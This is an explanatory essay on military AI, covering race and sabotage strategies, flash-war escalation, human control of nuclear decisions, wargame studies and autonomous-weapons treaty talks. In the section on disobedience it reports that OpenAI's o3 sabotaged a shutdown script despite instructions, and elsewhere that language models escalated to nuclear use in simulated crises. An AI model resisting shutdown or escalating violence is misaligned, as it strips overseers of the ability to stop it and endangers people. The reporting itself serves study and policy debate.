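In February, OpenAI staff wrote in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) that AI might work out a rival's technical secrets from scratch, without spies, inside a data center whose discoveries outsiders could not see. They also wrote that if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The US Navy would then still be completing its new class of missile submarines, which it planned for threats decades away. They offer this as an illustration and stress that there are few measurements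 of how much AI speeds up science.

### Race, sabotage or ride it out

Aschenbrenner's policy follows from his belief that a short lead could be decisive. He wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence well ahead of China and then use their lead to impose safety rules on everyone else. He considers a treaty fanciful at this stage, since either side could break it and reach superintelligence before the other could respond. He also wants the lead for safety, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that it could control its systems, while one two months ahead could not.

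But a rival cannot know that the leader will spend those two years on safety. Pruet and colleagues describe two countries, one permanently behind in AI, and ask when the weaker would attack the other's program. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the weaker country loses more by attacking than by waiting. If AI brings a decisive advantage all at once, an attack becomes much more attractive. So the more widely people believe Aschenbrenner's forecast, the more dangerous it is for a country to be visibly ahead in AI.

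Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this danger can be a source of stability. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might start by quietly corrupting a training run and, in the extreme case, bomb data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they propose that governments agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centers far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

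Whether a government carries out such a threat depends on numbers it can only guess. Suppose it thinks a rival's project has a 20 percent chance of producing a decisive lead, which would do it 100 points of harm. Sabotage has a 50 percent chance of stopping the project and would bring retaliation that does 8 points of harm. Sabotage then prevents 10 points of harm on average and causes 8, so it is worth doing. If the government thinks the chance of a decisive lead is 10 percent, sabotage prevents only 5 points and is not worth doing, but nobody can now tell a 10 percent chance from a 20 percent one.

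Nuclear weapons were easier to monitor than AI. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, American and British weather aircraft carried paper filters that picked up radioactive particles after the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, and even then some officials in Washington did not want to believe the result. There will probably be no equivalent way to detect superintelligence, because a company speeding up its research looks much the same from outside whether it is about to pass a threshold or stall. States might therefore sabotage harmless projects and miss the dangerous one. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only early, because once the lead is large enough, the powerful systems already exist.

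*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, credits Hendrycks and colleagues with starting a necessary debate but proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Resilience is also the core of a RAND strategy from April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI weapons as they appear, so that a rival who got ahead would gain too little to make aggression worthwhile. They advise against both betting on winning the race and trying to slow it down. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became steadier as their nuclear forces became harder to destroy.

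Replacing vulnerable cryptography is an example of this strategy, since it protects a country whether or not its rival finds the flaw. Other examples are putting more submarines on patrol and adding spare communication links and decoys. These measures do not threaten anyone's survival or depend on detecting a secret threshold. Brian Jackson of RAND adds a competitive reason in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). He describes AI competition as partly a marathon, in which accidents, misuse and disruption count against a country's gains, so a country that handles them well could come out ahead.

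Resilience has its own weaknesses. A government cannot prepare for a weapon nobody has thought of, and if AI reversed the cost-exchange ratio, each new silo or submarine would cost more than a rival would spend to neutralize it. Preparations can also look threatening, because a country that protects itself very well has less to fear from starting a war. Still, Rideout is the safer choice while nobody can estimate the probabilities, because preparing for a breakthrough that never comes mostly wastes money, whereas bombing a data center to prevent it could start a war.

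### What participants chose in RAND's exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run six times, in which participants had to advise a president on this choice. In the scenario, called Two Moonshots, US intelligence first reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support. Someone playing the national security adviser led the discussion.

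Participants spent much of their effort judging whether to believe China's timetable and the company's announcement. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give whoever had it first a lasting advantage. Many favored more investment, looser energy regulation and access to sensitive or classified data for the laboratories.

Their advice followed their beliefs about that advantage. People who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a great deal took more seriously measures that could help American companies but might destabilize relations with China in a crisis, and they wanted to act faster than normal government procedures allow. Those who worried more about the safety of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

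Predd and colleagues were studying how people reason in a crisis, so the exercises cannot show which group was right about the advantage, but they do show how much depends on an estimate that participants had little way to check. The scenario gave China 12 months to reach AGI, which did not include the time needed to turn it into weapons. If Pimpale is right that building a disarming force would take two to five more years, a president would have time for the normal procedures, except against an attack that needed only code.

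## Could people stop a war fought at machine speed?

An attack made only of code would also be the hardest to call off, because it could do its damage and set off an automatic response before either government knew about it. Scharre calls fighting that escalates this way a "flash war", after the "flash crashes" that trading software has caused in financial markets. Two evenly matched systems could start such a war without malfunctioning, by each following its owner's instructions, even if neither owner wanted it.

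### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented flash crash hit American markets on 6 May 2010. Two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in a joint report that September. Prices had been falling all day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses. It used a program whose main instruction was to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

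High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding much for long, so by 2:41 they were selling too, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume without bringing in new buyers, and the fund's program, which sold in step with volume, sold faster. The price fell 3 percent in four minutes. In one 14-second stretch the high-frequency firms traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, while the price dropped another 1.7 percent.

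At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms had set their own systems to pause when prices moved too far, and with those firms out of the market, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m., and the exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades.

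Researchers still argue over the cause. Regulators blamed the fund's program, but the futures exchange disputed this. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to fraud for placing large fake orders that day and on other days. None of these accounts involves a program acting against its owner's instructions.

The five-second halt came from a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading automatically when prices move too far. Regulators have since added limits for individual shares, and a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 normally stops the whole stock market for 15 minutes. A pause lets people find out whether bad news or only a runaway program is pushing prices down, and it gives investors who think prices are too low time to buy.

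### Why nobody can halt a war the same way

A stock exchange can stop trading because every order passes through its computers and every trader has accepted its rules. Armies run their own systems and answer to no such authority. The United Nations Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it cannot switch off anyone's drones. A pause also helps one side more than the other, since the loser can use it to reload. Exchanges can cancel mistaken trades afterward, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Investors came back after the 2010 flash crash because the companies were worth about as much at 3 p.m. as at 2 p.m., whereas a government that has lost a ship to another country's mistake has a new reason to fight.

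Scharre told Rodriguez that there is no way to call a timeout in war. He liked the idea of a speed limit on warfare but did not know how anyone could impose one.

Machine speed removes the time in which people could notice and stop an escalation, though it doesn't cause the escalation itself. Suppose each country's system responds to an attack with 1.2 times the force it received. This can happen even if neither government wants it, because a system ordered to respond in kind will do it if it overestimates the damage to its own side by a fifth. After 38 responses, the force is about a thousand times what it was at the start. At one response an hour, that takes about a day and a half, and diplomats have time to step in. At one a second, it takes 38 seconds. If each response is only 0.9 times the attack before it, the exchange dies out at any speed.

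Physical weapons slow this down. If each response needs a ten-minute drone flight, 38 responses take more than six hours, and both sides would probably run short of drones first. Attacks over computer networks have no such delay, and Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI to be in cyberwarfare. His example is Conficker, a worm that spread across the internet from 2008. A task force of companies and officials fought one version after another, but people designed each new version by hand, which gave defenders time in between. Malware that could adapt itself would leave them no such interval.

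On land and at sea, Scharre still expects the change to take decades. Machines now control only small areas, such as a ship's missile defenses, and he expects these to grow until thousands of drones on each side are reacting to one another along an entire front. He made this estimate in October 2025, before most of the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic. But he also stressed that militaries change cautiously, and faster AI research does not directly alter that.

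### What Petrov's decision shows

People who argue for keeping humans in the loop usually cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of five American missiles was false. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket launches. Petrov's instructions were to report an attack to his superiors, but he reported a malfunction.

Rodriguez writes that a report from Petrov would almost certainly have triggered a retaliatory strike. This is less certain than Rodriguez suggests, because senior commanders would still have had to order the strike, and ground radars would have shown no missiles a few minutes later. Still, Petrov kept a false alarm out of a process that allowed very little time, during one of the worst years of the Cold War.

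But his reasoning, that a real attack would be much larger, worked only because the false alarm showed so few launches. If the satellites had shown 500, the same reasoning would have led him to report an attack. Petrov doubted that his colleagues would have done as he did, and we can't tell from one officer's correct guess how often others would guess right. People can also make the wrong call, as the Patriot crew did when it shot down the Tornado in 2003.

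A programmer could also have written Petrov's rule into the software, if anyone had thought of it. Suppose a system raises such a false alarm once in ten years, and the chance of a real surprise attack is one in a thousand each year. Then about 100 of every 101 alarms are false, and anyone who assumes a fault will almost always be right. But nobody knows the real chance of a surprise attack. As Scharre points out, engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but they have no record of surprise nuclear attacks to check a warning system against.

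People can correct such a system, but they can also feed it false information. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built one called VRYAN to estimate how likely an American surprise attack was, using signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. The KGB judged its agents by how much they reported, so the agents sent in bogus information. Petrov's case is good evidence for giving a person time to question a warning, but weaker evidence that the person will question it.

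### Language models as heads of state

To study how AI would behave in such a crisis, researchers have had language models play national leaders. In the best-known early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, make military or foreign policy decisions for simulated countries. The models could negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated at first, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally made violent or nuclear attacks. Those models are now several generations old.

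In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer language models play each other as leaders of rival nuclear superpowers, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's move. The action did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation imitated an accident by replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one, and only that player knew.

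The percentages below are shares of the games each model played. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on the battlefield, and strategic ones for use against the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

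Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 had acted with restraint for 18 turns, which led Gemini to predict a conventional attack just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, but no model chose any of them, even when it was losing.

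GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six games without one. The deadline set the turn on which a losing position would become a final defeat, but did not give the model less time to think. The result is therefore more about how a player acts when it believes its last chance is about to pass than about how haste affects judgment. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effects.

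*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less escalation in a much larger test. It used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

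GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so different models can't fully explain the gap. Part of it arises because a model has more chances to use nuclear weapons in a game than in a single question. A player with a 2 percent chance of using them on each turn would do so in about 28 percent of 16-turn games, roughly Payne's average length. GPT-5.2 used them in 64 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setup. Payne's models faced an opponent who hit back, played leaders with assigned personalities and sometimes had a deadline, while Jensen and colleagues asked single multiple-choice questions.

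Neither format is much like a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues offered no option to message the enemy privately, consult allies or ask for more information, and they had no human answers for comparison. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave a US-China crisis scenario to both language models and national security experts, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive. A model may also treat the exercise as a game, in which surrendering is simply losing. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) sensibly concludes that such experiments can suggest and stress-test ideas about strategy but cannot stand in for leaders, bureaucracies or the public.

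When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. A military staff that tested such a model once would not know what it would recommend next time, let alone how it would react to an equally inconsistent enemy model.

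### Promises about nuclear weapons

The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have all said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, have not.

Governments' statements about human control of nuclear weapons vary a good deal in wording, as the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and carrying out the president's decisions, while Congress's version covers only carrying them out. China wrote in November 2025 that human beings must take "the ultimate responsibility," which could describe an official who signs whatever the software recommends. Russia says human judgment plays a decisive role but opposes the phrase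 "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the law does not define it.

The nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions and are not holding talks on how to enforce the principle, according to the Arms Control Association. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, also reports little clarity about what governments mean by "human in the loop" or "human control." Most of the statements would allow a president to have only six minutes to accept or reject an AI system's assessment. They would also allow the president to get all information from that system, though the American wording might not.

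The promises also cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A flash war would probably begin in computer networks or with conventional weapons, and it could damage radars and communications that nuclear forces also use. People would still make the nuclear decision, but they would have to make it sooner and with less information.

Some governments may not want to wait for a person to decide. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think automated launch could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Their precedent is the Soviet "dead hand," a system built to order retaliation if an attack killed the leadership, although by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to act. A North Korean law of 2022 calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear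 forces. The law may mean standing orders to officers rather than software, but in either case a swarm that attacked a command bunker could trigger a launch.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

At their Washington summit in late September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on "super intelligence," the Trump administration's term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said the two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

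Progress since then has been modest. Defense officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but the Pentagon announced no specific agreements. On 10 November Bessent described plans to discuss pre-release testing and human control of advanced models, and to set up a direct line for reporting serious incidents. He did not say whether the line was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). It is also unclear whether a drone collision or a misdirected cyberattack would count as an AI incident.

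In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

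Lacey's war would meet that standard because a president would approve the commander's intent and launch the operation, even though machines would do everything afterward. The word "major" leaves a second gap, because a flash war would grow out of small engagements that nobody had launched as a major operation. The understanding still has some value, since it would rule out a machine starting a war by itself and gives diplomats a starting point for more precise terms.

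### If the machines stop obeying

If AI systems that no longer follow orders won a war, humans would not have won it, whichever country built the systems. Rendall and colleagues list losing control of AI as one of three dangers of an AI race, along with losing the race and provoking a war. They think racing makes loss of control more likely because rivals neglect safety.

AI disobedience and flash war are separate problems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. A captain who switches on automatic defenses no longer chooses each target but still controls what happens to the ship. A cabinet that wants a ceasefire but cannot get one has lost control at the level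 that matters most, even if every drone is following its instructions.

Direct evidence of disobedience comes mainly from laboratory tests on language models. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of math problems and warned it that a script might shut down its computer before it finished. In 7 of 100 runs the model sabotaged the script, although the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. The sabotage may have been only a way to finish the task.

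A missile defense that compares radar tracks with fixed rules cannot do anything of this kind. The result is more relevant to Lacey's command agents, which would pursue a mission for hours and might treat an order to stop as an obstacle. Unlike o3, military systems also face enemies who will try to forge that order. Engineers therefore have to build in some distrust of orders to stop, but if a system distrusts them too much, its own side cannot call it off.

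### Ways to slow a war down

A hotline works only if the other side answers. Beijing suspended military communication with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. Even a reliable hotline is too slow to stop an exchange that lasts seconds, but it can help in the hours afterward, when one government needs to explain that the first shot was an accident and the other has to decide whether to believe it.

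An army can limit its own machines without anyone else's consent. In the earlier example, suppose one country keeps responding with 1.2 times the force it receives, but the other caps its responses at 0.8 times. Each pair of responses then multiplies the force by 0.96, so the exchange shrinks, though it takes 17 pairs to halve. One side's restraint can therefore stop an escalation that depends on both sides. The restrained side takes more damage than it inflicts, and an enemy who learned of the cap could exploit it. A government can reduce these disadvantages by capping only counterattacks and letting its missile defenses run at full speed.

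Scharre regards circuit breakers as vital, though he sees no good equivalent for a whole war. The closest thing an army could build by itself is a slower mode, in which systems that fought more engagements in a minute than planners had expected would switch to pure defense and wait for a person. In the 2010 stock market crash, the exchange's halt helped because it stopped everyone at once, while the pauses that individual firms had programmed took buyers out of the market and made some prices worse. An army that slowed down alone could likewise make things worse by giving its enemy an opening, and fear of that drives both sides to automate. Slower modes are therefore most practical for forces that can survive a bad first hour.

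Navies would give up the least by agreeing to rules of conduct for autonomous craft. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed how their warships should behave near each other, and in 2021 Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It could require uncrewed vessels to keep a set distance, to signal that they are operating autonomously and to move away if another ship challenges them. China and the United States already have rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. The two countries reviewed these rules in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to China Military Online's short report *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), which does not mention uncrewed craft. Rules for autonomous craft would lapse once a war began, but both navies could follow them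 in peacetime without giving up any speed in battle, and so prevent collisions that might escalate.

If a war did start, machines might in one respect be easier to stop than soldiers. In 1918 the Allies and Germany signed the armistice soon after 5 a.m. on 11 November and set it to begin at 11, so that the order had time to reach the front. More than 2,700 men died that day. A swarm in contact with its headquarters could stop within seconds, and weapons whose orders expire would stop even if they had lost contact. Each government could see whether the other's drones had stopped flying, but would find it much harder to tell whether the other's AI agents hidden in its own power grid had stopped.

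## What can rules on autonomous weapons do?

An army can put expiry times on its own orders, but it cannot make its enemy do the same. Governments have been discussing common rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and most of them now want a treaty. The rules they are considering would limit what a machine may attack without a person's approval. These rules would slow a war only indirectly and would not restrict the research that produces better AI.

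### Who selects the target

The debate is about whether a person or the weapon itself selects and attacks a target. Ukraine's Lupynis falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon because a pilot chooses its target. The definition does include a drone that searches an area and attacks whatever matches its stored description of a tank, even if that description is a simple heat pattern and involves no AI. The Turkish outlet Anews explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where.

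The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. A machine may be able to count the people near a bridge, but the advantage of destroying the bridge depends on the military plan. It may be large an hour before an enemy column crosses and almost nothing once the column has crossed. An officer can judge this before launch, but the judgment goes out of date while the weapon searches, so supporters of new rules want to limit how long a weapon may search and over how large an area.

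Russia replies that existing law is enough. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the law already applies fully to weapons with AI, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Austria answered that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria's argument is stronger, because two governments can both accept the ban on indiscriminate attacks and still disagree about whether a drone may search a town for an hour unsupervised.

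Critics also worry that nobody would answer for a wrongful killing. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, argue that it makes no sense to hold a weapon responsible, which removes a deterrent against harmful acts. Suppose a drone mistakes an ambulance for an army truck. One officer chose the search area, a company trained the software and another unit installed an update. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so perhaps none of them committed a war crime. But a pilot who bombs an ambulance by honest mistake is usually not a criminal either, and the state is responsible in both cases. The worry is more serious when a system repeats an error hundreds of times because nobody was assigned to check it. A rule that made a named officer responsible for knowing the weapon's limits would deal with much of that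 problem.

Predictability is a separate concern. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. Software can fail in conditions its makers never tested, and an enemy will look for those conditions. Russia's delegate said the weapons could significantly reduce the harm that war does. That can be true, since a drone that guides itself onto a tank does less damage to the street than a volley of unguided shells. But a precise weapon can still be aimed at the wrong target, as the Tomahawks that struck the school in Minab were.

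The moral objection is that killing people because sensor data match a profile treats them as objects, and better accuracy would not answer it. Skeptics point out that a shell does not consider its victims either. Supporters of limits reply that somebody decided to fire the shell at those people and could have decided not to. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature." A warship or a missile is a military objective by nature, whereas an apartment block can become one if, for example, snipers use it.

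The ICRC's proposal would also answer much of the objection that defense needs speed. Its ban covers autonomous weapons that target people, so a ship could leave its automatic guns switched on to shoot down missiles and attack drones. In infantry fighting, however, an army whose radio links were jammed could not send autonomous drones to hunt enemy soldiers, which would put it at a disadvantage if its enemy ignored the ban.

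### Two more years in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

A group of government experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement, and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. They describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, call for human judgment and control, and list ways to reduce risk and assign responsibility. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2025), included a rule against states making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Using such weapons is already illegal, so the draft mainly added restrictions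 on building and trading them.

Delegations disputed even these modest elements. Austria complained that a few delegations had removed important paragraphs at the last minute. Turkey said that the words about control and judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant human control, according to another United Nations transcript. China welcomed the experts' report and said it supported developing rules. But in a 2018 paper for the talks, it had described the weapons at issue so narrowly that one with a working off switch might not count. In the same paper, China listed the ability to learn and expand functions beyond what people expect as a characteristic of these weapons, a rare link between the talks and self-improving AI.

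The convention's members met for their Seventh Review Conference from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to an AFP report in Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

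The meeting ended on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and in 2028 they will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Delegations settled on "elaborate" because some had refused to accept the word "negotiate," the conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

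Russia justified its refusal as it had in September, by saying that existing law suffices. The Associated Press attributes the resistance of Russia, the United States and other leading developers of AI weapons to a wish for fewer constraints. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued before the conference with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, called for a treaty to be negotiated within a year. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said after the conference that the path to a binding agreement was "still open," and that the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

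Support is broader in New York. In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a nonbinding resolution that, according to the ICRC, calls on states to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. It had 163 states in favor (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The year before, the committee passed another nonbinding resolution, which only looked ahead to future negotiations, by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025).

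The UN General Assembly can act by majority, so supporters could write a treaty there without Russian or American consent. Supporters of a nuclear weapons ban did this in 2017, and no nuclear-armed state has joined their treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could still discourage other countries from buying such weapons, but it would do little to slow the armies most likely to fight at machine speed.

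### What Washington requires of itself

The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, since 2012. Its last known update was in 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Pentagon deliberately left "appropriate" flexible. American officials have explained that people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it by hand.

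The Pentagon's directive requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised defenses that protect a base or ship by shooting down incoming weapons do not need that review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. In practice, the Pentagon's position on missile defense is close to the ICRC's. But the directive does not prohibit weapons that target people, and a secretary of defense can rewrite it without asking Congress or any foreign government.

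The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 put more weight on speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to make the newest AI models available within 30 days of their public release and to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." This made rivalry, the fourth step of the argument, official policy. The strategy did not repeal the directive, and its 30-day goal applies to models in general, most of which will never control a weapon. But the goal does make careful testing harder, because staff have a month to learn how a new model fails.

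Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two later came into conflict over allowing "any lawful use" of Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, so a contract allowing any lawful use would allow them.

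In March 2026, after talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so it could stop its contractors from using Claude on military work. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for the company's public statements. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. They also cited times Claude had refused tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

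Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have decided by early December, so the designation stands.

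The two sides also describe the disputed limits differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two limits at the center of the lawsuits. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities." It also cites a CNBC report that the military had used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

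For a few months, a company's contract terms limited autonomous weapons more strictly than anything governments had agreed in Geneva. The limit failed because the Pentagon could punish the supplier and buy from its competitors. If every leading American company had insisted on the same terms, the government would have had a harder choice, though it could still have changed the law or used models that anyone can download.

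### Would such rules slow a war down?

A rule about who selects targets does not limit the speed of fighting. Lacey could argue that officers exercised their judgment in advance when they wrote the commander's intent, and a text that asks only for "context-appropriate" judgment and control might not contradict him. Turkey's reading, that nobody has to control the weapon constantly, would support his argument.

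Limits on scale would instead cap the number of attacks each authorization covers. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to plan and authorize a launch, and a treaty allows at most ten attacks per authorization. One officer could then authorize 300 attacks an hour, compared with 40 if a person spent 90 seconds reviewing each attack. A force that wanted to make 100,000 attacks an hour would need about 330 officers on duty instead of 2,500. An army could find that many officers, but it could not multiply its attacks without also training more people, whereas with no limit one authorization could cover all 100,000. Each group of attacks would also end unless someone chose to continue.

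Such a cap would be a kind of speed limit on war, which Scharre wanted but did not know how to impose. The ICRC has favored limits on duration, area and scale for years. But Russia's position would let the army using the weapons set the numbers, and a commander who feared losing would set them high.

Even a strict treaty would not cover software that only recommends targets. People approved the strike on the school in Minab and the targets that Lavender proposed in Gaza, so neither involved an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. A ban might even encourage armies to keep human control in name only, since a commander could comply by having someone click once per target. Amoroso and colleagues would regulate such software without waiting for an agreement on autonomous weapons, but they admit that relations between the big powers make a treaty unlikely soon.

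The rules also leave out cyberspace, where a flash war could move fastest. The Geneva convention deals with conventional weapons, and Directive 3000.09 exempts cyber operations. Two countries could obey both while their software agents attacked each other's power grids faster than either government could follow.

### Can anyone check?

Governments accept limits on weapons more readily when they can detect cheating. In the automation game from earlier, each side gets 3 points a year if both keep people in command and 2 if both automate, while a side that automates alone gets 4. Over ten years, keeping the agreement earns a government 30 points. If both sides automate once cheating is discovered, a cheater scores higher than that only by staying hidden for more than five years. A government caught after three years gets 12 plus 14, or 26, while one caught after six gets 24 plus 8, or 32.

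That calculation assumes no war breaks out in the meantime. A government that expects to fight next year, or to win outright while it is ahead, will not care about the later penalty.

Nuclear treaties relied on measurements by inspectors. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement would reveal what an AI system will do. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

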